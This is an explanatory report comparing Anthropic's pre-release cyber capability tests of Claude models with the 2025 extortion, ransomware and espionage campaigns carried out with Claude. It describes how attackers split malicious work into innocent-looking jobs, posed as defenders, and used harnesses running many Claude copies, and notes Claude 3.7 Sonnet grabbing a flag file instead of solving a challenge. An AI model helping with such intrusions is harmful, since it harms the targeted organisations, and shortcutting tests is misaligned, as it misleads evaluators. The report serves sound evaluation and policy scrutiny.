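# Cyber tests of Claude models before release, compared with the 2025 intrusions carried out with them

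## How AI models are tested for hacking ability, and which Claude models were on sale during the attacks

Anthropic is an American company that builds and sells Claude, a family of large language models. Customers reach Claude through a chat website, through a programming interface for their own software, and through Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands in a terminal. In 2025 criminals and a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, disclosed the case of a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, disclosed the Chinese group's attacks.

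Anthropic tested its models for hacking ability before it sold them, and did not judge that ability to be a catastrophic risk. Assessing whether the tests missed something requires knowing what they measured and which model each attacker used. Anthropic has published a good deal about the tests, but its two reports on the attacks give only the names Claude and Claude Code, not the specific models.

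### System cards, verdicts and uplift

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, giving the results of its safety tests and the reasons for the release decision. The most relevant card for the 2025 attacks is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires tests in three areas before a release: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and the model's ability to work on its own. The company's Frontier Red Team runs the tests and writes a report. A second internal team criticises the report, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to release the model.

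The testers try several snapshots of a model from different points in training, including versions without the safety training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. The decision-makers see the best score any snapshot reached. The aim is to find out what the model can do, while separate tests cover whether it would agree to. Anthropic noted that refusals had not lowered the models' results on the hacking tests.

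A test score counts the problems a model solved. To draw a conclusion from it, a developer must also judge how much harm a model with that score could do. Anthropic had no fixed line for judging this in hacking, because its policy sets no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. It instead borrowed two labels from the policy's scale of AI Safety Levels. In the cyber sense, "ASL-3" means that a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or multiply the operations of elite ones, and "ASL-4" means that it could do the same for sophisticated state-level groups. ASL-3 is also the name of a set of safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 under those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons such as biological ones, not because of the model's hacking ability.

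Both labels rest on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) measures uplift in speed, scale and depth. An attacker gains speed by mapping a victim's network in an hour instead of a week, and scale by robbing ten companies in the time one used to take. Measuring uplift properly requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic ran such trials for biological weapons, but its list of cyber tests includes only challenges that the model attempts by itself. Any statement about uplift to hackers is therefore an inference from what the model can do alone.

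### From puzzles to simulated networks

Most of those challenges are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. Someone sets up a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. For example, a website's login form might pass whatever the visitor types straight to a database. The solver notices the flaw, types a database command in the password field, and reads the flag from the database. The format appeals to AI testers largely because a flag is either right or wrong, so a computer can score thousands of attempts without a human judge.

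Anthropic sorts its capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges by skill. "Web" challenges involve websites, and "crypto" challenges involve flawed encryption. In "pwn" challenges, the model must take control of insecure software on a remote server, and in "rev" challenges, it must work out what a compiled program does without the source code. Some challenges come from Cybench, a public set of 40 from four competitions. Anthropic and its partners wrote others, intended to be harder than the public ones and closer to real attacks. Difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Easy challenges should take a person less than an hour and a half, medium ones up to four hours and hard ones much longer, though Anthropic calls these times very rough.

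A typical CTF involves one machine that is certain to have a weakness. An intruder in a real organisation has to find out which machines exist, get into one, collect passwords, use them to move to the next machine (lateral movement) and copy the data out, and may find no weakness at all. A network challenge tests part of that chain by making the model find and exploit weaknesses across several connected machines. Anthropic had four. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an attack can run from start to finish. Anthropic used three, with 25 to 50 machines each, from a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University.

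Anthropic treats the network challenges and the ranges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It uses the web, crypto and pwn puzzles to help assess what it calls sub-catastrophic risks, and gives ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as an example. So a model could be quite useful to a ransomware gang and still not count as a catastrophic risk by Anthropic's criteria.

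A language model by itself produces only text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to split up work. For the CTFs, Claude had a code editor, a tool for running several terminal sessions at once, and Kali, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with standard hacking programs. On the ranges it had Incalmo, a harness for offensive work that included some of the knowledge of human experts. The harness is one part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, along with the prompts, the number of attempts and the budget. If testers elicit badly, the model scores lower than it could, and attackers may elicit better than testers do. The espionage group Anthropic described in November had built its own framework, which broke attacks into small tasks for many copies of Claude.

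### What thirty attempts do to a score

A model can fail a challenge on one attempt and solve it on another, so testers let it try more than once. Under pass@N, a challenge counts as solved if at least one of N attempts succeeds. Anthropic reported its hacking results at pass@30.

Suppose a model solves a certain challenge in 5% of single attempts. The chance that it fails thirty attempts in a row is 0.95^30, or about 0.21, so it has about a 79% chance of solving the challenge at least once in thirty attempts. In general, with a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

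| Success rate in a single attempt | Chance of a solve at pass@10 | Chance of a solve at pass@30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

A model can therefore be counted as solving a challenge at pass@30 even if it fails nineteen out of twenty attempts. Scores from testers who chose different values of N are also not comparable, because the same model would score 5% on this challenge with one attempt and 79% with thirty.

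For a developer who wants to rule out danger, the generous count is the cautious choice because it credits the model with tasks it solves only rarely. But thirty attempts can still miss rare successes. A model that succeeds nearly 10% of the time would fail all thirty about one time in twenty, and one that succeeds half a percent of the time would usually fail them all. Over a thousand attempts, the second model would almost certainly succeed at least once. An attacker who will accept any victim can make that many attempts. The extortionist in Anthropic's August report used Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which employees connect to a company network from outside.

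The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will fail on the thirtieth attempt too. Failure is also riskier in a real attack than in a test, because it can lock an account or alert a defender. Anthropic considered this less of a problem for web attacks, because an attacker can practice on his own copy of the software. It also doubted that success at a high N directly helps novices, who need the model to do everything unaided. Novices would also have trouble telling which of the thirty attempts worked, because a real target has no flag to confirm success as a CTF challenge does.

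### Which model each attacker could have used

Each system card has its own scores and verdict, so the comparison depends on which model the attackers used. In its online summary of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2026) mentions both the extortion case and the espionage campaign, again without giving the version used. Its misuse report of September 2026 names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but these are families with several versions each, and the statement covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The match below is therefore based on dates, and a version number from Anthropic would replace it.

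Anthropic gives release months for most of the models. ScriptByAI, an unofficial website, gives the days, and the dates match wherever both sources give one. People outside Anthropic ordinarily couldn't use a model before its release, but older models stay on sale alongside their successors, so an attacker in September 2025 could choose from several generations.

The table covers four campaigns. Anthropic identifies the actors behind three of them by the label GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and a number. GTG-2002 is the extortionist, GTG-5004 is a ransomware seller based in Britain, and GTG-1002 is the Chinese espionage group. In the fourth campaign, another Chinese actor, who has no published number, used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

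| Campaign and its known dates | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May 2025) | Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam campaign: nine months, reported August 2025 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only if it ran into August | No |
| GTG-5004: on sale from January 2025, reported August 2025 | Possible, and the newest of the five at the start | Possible for later versions | Possible for later versions | Only if it ran into August | No |
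| GTG-2002: identified June 2025, reported August 2025 | Possible but unlikely | Possible | Possible | Only if it ran into August | No |
| GTG-1002: detected mid-September 2025, start unknown | Possible but unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |

The "unlikely" entries are guesses based on the tool the attackers used. Both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 worked through Claude Code, which was released on 24 February 2025, the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an attacker with that tool had little reason to use an older model. A Russian-speaking malware developer in the August report also used Claude Code, among other ways of reaching Claude, so at least part of his work came after that date. The account of his case gives no other evidence of when he did it.

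The ransomware seller is the clearest case of an attack that began before the release of the models most people associate with these events. Anthropic reproduced his first sales offer, dated 17 January 2025, and judged that he could not have written such software without Claude. If that is true of the software he was selling in January, a model released in 2024 was enough to produce it. He kept improving the software, and Anthropic describes early, middle and latest stages without dating them. The Vietnam campaign is also hard to match to a model. It lasted nine months and ended by August 2025, so it began by about the end of November 2024, and possibly earlier. It probably spanned at least one model release, so it may have involved more than one model.

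Anthropic has given two dates for the extortion case that do not obviously fit together. In August it wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month", which taken literally means July or August. In November it referred to the same findings as "identified in June 2025". Perhaps someone wrote the first sentence during the June investigation and nobody updated it before publication, or perhaps the criminal carried on after Anthropic first noticed him. If the June date is right, the victims were attacked in May and June, so some attacks may predate the release of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May, and Opus 4.1 was not yet available. If the August date is right, Opus 4.1 was available for the last few weeks. Whether it was available matters little, since Anthropic describes it as an incremental improvement on Opus 4.

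Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts it found over the following ten days, so the campaign ended by about the 25th. Sonnet 4.5 went on sale on the 29th, so anyone who compares the November report with Sonnet 4.5's test results is comparing the attack with a model the attackers did not have. The campaign has no published start date. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, dates it to September 2025, probably based on Anthropic's account. If that is right, Opus 4.1 had been available for about a month when the campaign started.

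The Claude 4 system card is the best source for comparison with these two campaigns, with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card as the fallback. The uncertainty about which Claude 4 model the attackers used matters because Anthropic reached one joint conclusion about the hacking ability of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but ran only Opus 4 on the three cyber ranges, which it considered its most realistic test of autonomous attacks. If either attacker used Sonnet 4, the cheaper of the two, there is no range score to compare with what happened.

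## What Anthropic concluded about its models' hacking ability before release

Anthropic released five Claude models between February and September 2025 and published four documents about their safety tests. It did not conclude in any of them that a model's hacking ability called for stronger safeguards. The challenges and the wording of the conclusion changed each time, and in September Anthropic scored some challenges on single attempts instead of thirty, so the four sets of scores cannot be treated as a single series.

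### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* contains results for 36 graded cyber tasks, 23 easy and 13 medium. The model had thirty attempts at each puzzle and network challenge and five at each cyber range. It had the Kali machine and tools already described, and the testers prompted it to reason step by step and reflect on its progress. They tested both the version that went on sale and one not trained to refuse.

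| Type of task | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 6/7 | 1/1 |
| Crypto | 1/1 | 2/3 |
| Pwn | 5/11 | 0/2 |
| Rev | 0/1 | 0/3 |
| Network | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Cyber ranges, with the Incalmo harness | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 13/23 | 4/13 |

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four months older, had solved 11 of the easy tasks and 2 of the medium ones. The newer model was good at attacking websites but poor at nearly everything involving compiled software. It failed all four network challenges. Anthropic wrote that it struggled to chain steps by itself, but that more detailed step-by-step guidance might have been enough for it to succeed.

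Anthropic's most specific threshold in the four documents is for the pwn challenges. It wrote that a model must solve nearly all the easy and medium ones before it can give meaningful help in cyber operations, because real systems run more complex software and resist repeated intrusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 of 13. If the threshold is right, that model, released the same day as Claude Code, could not help a hacker much. Three months later, Anthropic weakened the statement to say that "consistent success" was "likely" the minimum, and gave no percentage.

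The results on the ranges gave a very different impression. Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied out all the target data at least once on two of the three simulated networks, and the larger of those two had 48 machines. On the hardest network it solved, it carried out most of the steps of a real data theft. It started from one Kali machine, broke into several web servers, and found login credentials there for employees' computers. It then took full control of some of those computers, found the credentials for all the database servers on one of them, and copied the data out.

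Anthropic saw this as a foreshadowing of what such models might soon do rather than a sign of immediate harm, because the Incalmo harness had handled the low-level commands and decisions and did not yet work outside these scenarios. That argument was reasonable in February, but it depends on attackers not having a more general harness of their own.

Anthropic ran no hard challenges on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its rule was to run them only if the model had solved medium challenges in network, pwn and one more category, or if security experts judged that it would considerably strengthen unsophisticated attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved medium tasks only in web, crypto and the ranges. The rule saves effort but can miss abilities, because a model that fails medium challenges may still solve hard ones. In May, Claude Opus 4 failed both medium rev challenges but solved the only hard one.

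Capturing a flag also doesn't always demonstrate skill. In one challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get its attack to work, so it searched the machine, found the flag in a file and submitted it. Anthropic reviewed some transcripts of solved pwn challenges to catch such false positives. On Cybench, the model solved 15 of the 34 challenges that Anthropic ran and its predecessor solved 14, but the company gave that benchmark little weight.

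Anthropic concluded that the model overall was "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds" to be released under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, but it gave no separate verdict on hacking. The danger it considered was that low-skilled criminals might launch many more attacks, or more destructive ones, and it was unsure whether even that would be catastrophic.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (19 March 2025) placed these results in a longer trend. The post describes such testing as a source of strategic warning, meaning advance notice of dangerous abilities. It reports that Claude's hacking improved in about a year from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate. Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a public set of high-school CTF challenges to solving nearly all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of Cybench within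 five attempts, up from about 5% for the best Claude model a year earlier. The team also wrote new challenges to make sure that the model had not simply seen the answers in training.

According to the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still trailed human experts and struggled to reverse-engineer programs and to explore and exploit a network without help. On its own, it could not succeed on ranges of about 50 machines. With Incalmo and simple instructions, Claude and several other language models could replicate an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic concluded that models at the time were not yet capable enough to substantially raise risks to national security. It also predicted that better models might make some of Incalmo's functions unnecessary, and by September it had stopped using Incalmo on the ranges for that reason.

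### The yardstick for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

The Claude 4 system card of May 2025 gave a threat model for each of Anthropic's two cyber labels, describing who would attack and how the harm would come about. ASL-3 covered help to unsophisticated or elite attackers, and ASL-4 covered help to state-level groups.

ASL-3 has two scenarios. In one, attacks already known to be capable of causing an economic catastrophe become somewhat more common. A low-level group might manage one against a poorly defended target with the model's help, or an elite group might run many operations in parallel, perhaps with a harness that contains expert knowledge. In the other scenario, ordinary cybercrime grows a great deal. Anthropic estimated that an average attack costs a large company a few million to tens of millions of dollars to repair, and that the total direct cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If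 models could carry out the less sophisticated attacks automatically, the total would rise even though no single attack was remarkable. Anthropic thought the main barrier was the difficulty of automating or speeding up such attacks.

The concern at ASL-4 is that a state with few resources could operate like a top-tier advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for the most skilled and best-funded hacking groups. Anthropic thought this was most likely if models became expert or superhuman at the advanced stages of an attack, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

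A model could approach ASL-3 by doing mediocre work quickly and in bulk, without solving any hard challenges, whereas Anthropic thought the most likely route to ASL-4 required the ability to solve them.

The policy has no formal cyber threshold, and the company wrote that cyber needed "ongoing assessment" instead. For most of the biological and autonomy tests in the same card, Anthropic named in advance the result that would concern it. In a survey on whether Opus 4 could automate AI research, for example, it would consider the result reassuring only if fewer than half of the staff surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. (None of the four staff members thought it could.) Anthropic set no such limit for any cyber test, so no score would have counted as a failure, and staff reached the verdict by judging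 the results as a whole.

### Scores and verdict for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Since February, Anthropic had increased the crypto challenges in its test set from 4 to 22 and the web challenges from 8 to 15, and had cut the pwn challenges from 13 to 9. The new set included hard challenges in every category except network. It had also lowered its estimate of how long a person needs for an easy challenge, from under three hours to under an hour and a half. Anthropic's scores below are at pass@30.

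| Test | Opus 4 | Easy, medium, hard | Sonnet 4 | Easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 12/15 | 11/11, 1/2, 0/2 | 11/15 | 10/11, 1/2, 0/2 |
| Crypto | 8/22 | 4/7, 2/6, 2/9 | 7/22 | 4/7, 1/6, 2/9 |
| Pwn (binary exploitation) | 5/9 | 4/5, 1/2, 0/2 | 3/9 | 3/5, 0/2, 0/2 |
| Rev (reverse engineering) | 4/8 | 3/5, 0/2, 1/1 | 3/8 | 3/5, 0/2, 0/1 |
| Network | 2/4 | 1/1, 1/3, none set | 1/4 | 1/1, 0/3, none set |
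| Cybench | 22/39 | not given | 22/39 | not given |
| Three cyber ranges, with Incalmo | Generally better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three, no figures | not given | Not run | not given |

The Cybench row overlaps with the others because its challenges are already counted in the categories above it. Anthropic gives no totals, but the five categories add up to 58 challenges, of which Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, 5 of the 15 medium ones and 3 of the 14 hard ones. Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard ones. With thirty attempts at each challenge, both models solved most of the problems that take a person up to an hour and a half and failed most of the longer ones.

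The two models got the same score on Cybench, a public benchmark, so the gap of six probably comes from the challenges that Anthropic and its partners wrote. Some of it could also come from the few Cybench challenges in categories for which Anthropic published no scores.

Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges, and no earlier Claude model had solved any without help. Anthropic considered any success on these challenges significant because they resemble real networks. It thought that a model able to explore a network and test its own hypotheses could meaningfully assist experts even if it succeeded only once in many attempts. With only four challenges, though, a single lucky run moves the score by 25 percentage points. Opus 4 had also solved at least one medium challenge in each of network, pwn, web and crypto, which seems to meet the February condition for moving on to hard challenges.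 Sonnet 4 had not, but Anthropic gave both models the hard challenges.

The published evidence is most limited for the ranges. Anthropic's only published range result for Opus 4 is the comparison in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already taken all the data on two of the three networks, so "generally better" could mean that Opus 4 also took all the data on the third, or only that it succeeded more often on the first two. In both cases Incalmo did part of the work.

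Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain." It said the improvement since the previous model was in line with general progress in coding and long tasks, and it expected later models to improve further.

The wording of the verdict matches neither of the two definitions. Anthropic did not write that the models were below ASL-3 in the cyber sense. The phrase "catastrophically risky" fits ASL-4 and the first ASL-3 scenario, which involves economic catastrophe. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers the second ASL-3 scenario, in which many small attacks add up. Most of the solved challenges were in web, crypto and pwn, the categories that Anthropic used to assess lesser harms such as ransomware. Anthropic published no conclusion about those harms, so readers in May 2025 could not learn from the verdict whether Opus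 4 would be useful to an extortionist.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because of weapons risk, not hacking. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although it reached the same conclusion about both models' hacking ability. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Several outside testing partners also told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The new safeguards therefore focused on biological risk. The British and American government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, including on cybersecurity, but the system card does not include their findings.

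### Whether the models would agree to help

Besides the ability tests above, Anthropic tested whether the models would comply with malicious requests when they had a coding agent's tools. It used 150 requests that its rules clearly prohibit, plus two sets of 50 that mixed borderline harmful requests with harmless ones. The published safety score, averaged over the three sets, was 88% for Opus 4, 90% for Sonnet 4 and 85% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model also loses points for refusing a harmless request, so these figures are not refusal rates.

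Anthropic said the score for both Claude 4 models rose to "close to 100%" with extra safeguards, including measures to steer the model and detect misuse after release. It gave no exact figure.

Four months later, in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave results for the 150 prohibited requests alone. Without extra safeguards, Sonnet 4 handled 89.3% of them safely, failing on 16, while Sonnet 4.5 failed on 2. The same card includes a test set in Claude Code, the tool attackers used in the two best-known campaigns, with three kinds of request. Some were openly malicious, such as an order to write a script that encrypts all files and demands payment. Others looked innocent but involved a file that contained malicious code. The rest were requests from defenders, such as for a report on how a piece of malware behaves, and the model was supposed to help with these.

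| Request in Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 with mitigations | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious (refused) | 80.0% | 98.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Innocent-looking request about a malicious file (refused) | 77.0% | 95.3% | 52.4% | 96.3% |
| Defender's request about malware (completed) | 54.3% | 79.3% | 87.0% | 91.6% |

The mitigations are extra instructions to the model and a reminder, each time it reads a file, to check whether the file is malicious. Anthropic wrote in September that it was using both in the live product, but did not say when it had started. Because the mitigations are part of Claude Code, an attacker who reached the model through the API with their own software presumably did not face them.

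The refusal rate of nearly 99% comes from tests that score individual requests, and requests that state their purpose are the easiest to refuse. The first row doesn't measure attacks that a criminal splits into small jobs, each of which an honest programmer might ask for. Every gain in the third row helps real defenders, but it also helps anyone who pretends to be one. Anthropic had already seen a similar problem in May, in tests on conversation rather than coding. Long conversations, and conversations that the user presented as research or education, sometimes led the models to give answers that were not clearly harmless.

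### Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025

Anthropic's policy requires a full round of tests only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model qualifies if its improvement on automated tests is equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar work have accumulated. Opus 4.1 came out less than eleven weeks after Opus 4 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), met neither condition.

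Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests on Opus 4.1. It did no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try by hand to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and arranged no new tests by government institutes. The only cyber score it published is for 35 of the Cybench challenges, with thirty attempts at each. Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16.

A gain of two challenges is small and may be due to chance. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges in May. Cybench has 40 challenges in total, so the August set of 35 can be missing at most five of those 39. Opus 4 should therefore have solved at least 17 again in August, but it solved 16. A change in the setup might explain the drop, or the results of thirty attempts may vary slightly each time. Either way, the same model's score changed by at least half as much as the supposed improvement from one model to the next.

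Anthropic reported incremental progress in hacking and concluded that Opus 4.1 remained below the ASL-4 thresholds in every area it had evaluated, although no formal threshold exists for cyber. It did not address ASL-3 for cyber. On the malicious coding tests, it found the new model about as compliant as Opus 4. These few automated results are all that Anthropic published about Opus 4.1's hacking ability before release, and the other evidence it relied on was about Opus 4. The espionage group may have used Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's most capable model on sale in early September.

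Four days after the release, Anthropic published *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), which describes how the company had quietly entered Claude in hacking contests for people throughout the year. Claude often placed in the top quarter but fell behind the best teams on the hardest problems. Anthropic warned in the post that AI could make it easier for attackers to automate exploiting basic vulnerabilities. The May scores show the same pattern of strengths, but placing ahead of three quarters of the entrants sounds less reassuring than being "not catastrophically risky".

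### Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025

Sonnet 4.5 did not meet the "notably more capable" condition either, but Anthropic tested its hacking ability much more thoroughly than Opus 4.1's. The company had become interested in AI as a tool for defenders and had trained the model specifically to find and patch vulnerabilities and to do basic penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. It acknowledged that many of these skills are equally useful to attackers.

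The tools were much the same as in May. Sonnet 4.5 solved over 80% of 37 Cybench challenges when given thirty tries at each (pass@30), about 20 percentage points more than earlier models. It also beat them at CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model receives a description of a known flaw in real software and must write an input that triggers it. Anthropic reported an average cost of $1.53 per try when it gave the model thirty tries at every flaw, which comes to about $46 per flaw. Successful tries averaged $0.81.

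Anthropic tested the more dangerous skills with 23 private challenges it had developed with Irregular, a security company that builds tests for AI models. For these it reported the average success rate in a single attempt, a much stricter measure than pass@30. Sonnet 4.5 did better than any earlier Claude model, with most of its gains on medium and hard challenges, but its success rate on expert-level challenges was close to zero.

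The ranges changed the most. The model now had only a command line on a Kali machine, without Incalmo. It succeeded if it took one critical asset, whereas in February it had to extract all the specified data. Anthropic compared the new standard to the one for a human red team. It reported separately how much of the total each model took and how many of five trials succeeded. At least one model obtained a critical asset on each of four networks, and no model did on five others. Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model to make any progress on one of the four, which had 30 machines, 15 of them web servers with a vulnerable version of Apache Struts. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently outperformed Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 was also tested on the ranges, but Anthropic published that result only after the summer's attacks, and it comes from a test without Incalmo.

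Anthropic took the five failures as evidence of a critical gap in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish, which it said significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. In the same chapter, it warned that a larger budget, better harnesses and repeated attempts might already get considerably more out of the models than existing tests did. The failures on the ranges therefore show what Sonnet 4.5 did with a bare command line and five tries, but are weaker evidence of what it could have done with a good harness and a patient operator.

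Anthropic's main conclusion was that current AI models, Sonnet 4.5 included, "do not yet possess the capabilities necessary to substantially increase the number or scale" of catastrophes caused by cyberattacks. It also reported that feedback from red teamers suggested Sonnet 4.5 was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations," which later events have called into question. This second finding is based on experts' impressions, not a score. In the cyber chapter, Anthropic does not say how many red teamers there were, how long they worked or what harness they used, so it is hard to tell how much effort went into the assessment.

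Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and its system card on 29 September. By then it knew about the espionage campaign, having detected the suspicious activity in mid-September, but the card's cyber chapter, which contains the red teamers' assessment, does not mention the campaign. Anthropic has not explained why. The investigators may not yet have worked out how much of the attack Claude had carried out, or the chapter may already have been finished.

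In early October, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) announced that AI models had become useful for cybersecurity in practice and not just in theory. Six weeks later, the company presented the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated predominantly by AI (Fortune, 2025). The attackers did not have Sonnet 4.5, so the campaign does not directly contradict the red teamers' findings. But Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.5 as similar to or better than its predecessors on almost every cyber test, and the company's main conclusion was about all current models, including those the espionage group could have used.

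## What outside testers and government institutes found

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked on the hacking tests for Claude 4, and the British and American government institutes examined some Claude models before release. Anthropic also entered Claude in hacking competitions meant for people, where the organisers set the problems. The fullest set of independent scores is for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

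### Irregular's evaluation of Claude 4

Irregular had already assessed Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic. Its evaluation of Claude 4, *From Scripts to Strategy*, covers 48 challenges in the five categories Anthropic used: web, cryptography, binary exploitation, reverse engineering and network. Opus 4 solved 31 (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52%). Anthropic introduced the evaluation in a short post, *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, on 15 July 2025, about eight weeks after the models went on sale.

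These scores almost certainly come from the same runs that Anthropic describes, because the numbers solved are the same and Irregular refers readers to Anthropic's system card for the detailed results. Irregular adds an account of how the models succeeded and failed.

One challenge was a website that recognised logged-in visitors by a number from 0 to 999, stored in a cookie, so an attacker could try every number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never found this flaw. It focused too narrowly on the last file it had read and tried unrelated attacks. Sonnet 4 sometimes found it, often after trying a series of generic website weaknesses. Opus 4 found it by reading the source code.

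In a second web challenge, the model had to trick the site into including a private file in a PDF that the site generated, and extract the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. Sonnet 4 usually spotted the flaw but could rarely exploit it, while Opus 4 completed the whole attack in well over half of its attempts. Pass@30 scores don't reflect much of this difference, so the gap between 31 and 25 may understate how much more useful Opus 4 was to someone who needed an attack to work quickly.

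Opus 4's solution to a challenge on a Windows network impressed Irregular most. An administrator had logged in to a machine the model already controlled, and the model had to get from there to the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. The usual method is to extract passwords from the machine's memory with the program Mimikatz. Opus 4 instead noticed the administrator's running programs, stole an access token from one of them, and used it to schedule a task with the administrator's rights. Irregular compared this to the way human penetration testers adapt.

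The models' main weakness was keeping to a long plan. Irregular found that small setbacks could derail an entire attack and make the models lose track of their objective. In one run, Sonnet 4 tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist. It diagnosed the error correctly and created the folder, but then abandoned the script and tried something else. In another, it wrote a program to scan a network for a server, but the program skipped addresses 51 to 199. Both models also had trouble applying their knowledge. They would choose Mimikatz when it was the right tool, then misread its output or give it the wrong parameters.

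Irregular said planning remained a challenge "without extensive scaffolding", meaning without a harness that keeps the model on course. A person watching the session could also have told Sonnet 4 to go back to its script. The finding is good evidence that Claude 4 would have struggled to run a long attack unattended, but much weaker evidence about an attack that a person supervised or a harness divided into short jobs.

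Irregular did not estimate how much Claude 4 would help an attacker, but it did for the next model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, which also included challenges in evading security controls, concluded that Sonnet 4.5 would give "only limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator" because it could not solve most of the hard challenges. That reasoning is questionable, because a moderately skilled criminal may mostly want easy work done quickly. Irregular would presumably have expected the same or less help from Opus 4, since Sonnet 4.5 outperformed the earlier models.

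### How Irregular rates difficulty

Anthropic's labels of easy, medium and hard come from a scale that Irregular devised and described in *Introducing SOLVE*. Someone who knows the solution to a challenge scores, from 0 to 10, how hard it is to read the code, find the vulnerability, write the exploit and acquire any specialist knowledge needed. The formula that combines the four scores works roughly like taking the highest, so a challenge with simple code and a very difficult exploit still gets a high score. Irregular expects a newcomer to security research to solve an easy challenge, an experienced researcher a medium one and an expert a hard one.

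Irregular checked the scale against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (measured logarithmically) and 72% of the variation in how long the first team took to solve it. That is a good fit for a scale that can be applied without running a competition, though 16 challenges is a small sample.

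The published version of the scale does not cover simulated network attacks, but Anthropic used it to rate its four network challenges, which are among the tests it treats as key indicators of catastrophic risk. It rated one as easy and three as medium without explaining how, so it is unclear what skill a model lacks when it fails a "medium" network challenge. Irregular also doubts that what is hard for a person is equally hard for a model.

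### Why 48 challenges and not 58

Irregular and the Claude 4 system card report the same numbers of solved challenges, but Irregular calculates its success rates out of 48 challenges, while the system card lists 58. Out of 58, the success rates would be 53% for Opus 4 and 43% for Sonnet 4.

Neither company has explained the difference in the documents that report the scores. The system card Anthropic published in May 2025 has the same category totals as the version it revised in July and September, so a later correction is not the reason. Irregular may have left out ten challenges. If so, both models must have failed all ten, because the numbers solved match. That is possible, since there were at least 17 medium and hard challenges that neither model solved. The difference may also be an addition error, since counting 12 crypto challenges instead of 22 gives exactly 48. Both explanations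 are guesses. The number of challenges each model solved is the same either way, but the system card's totals give lower percentages than Irregular's.

### The institutes' test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

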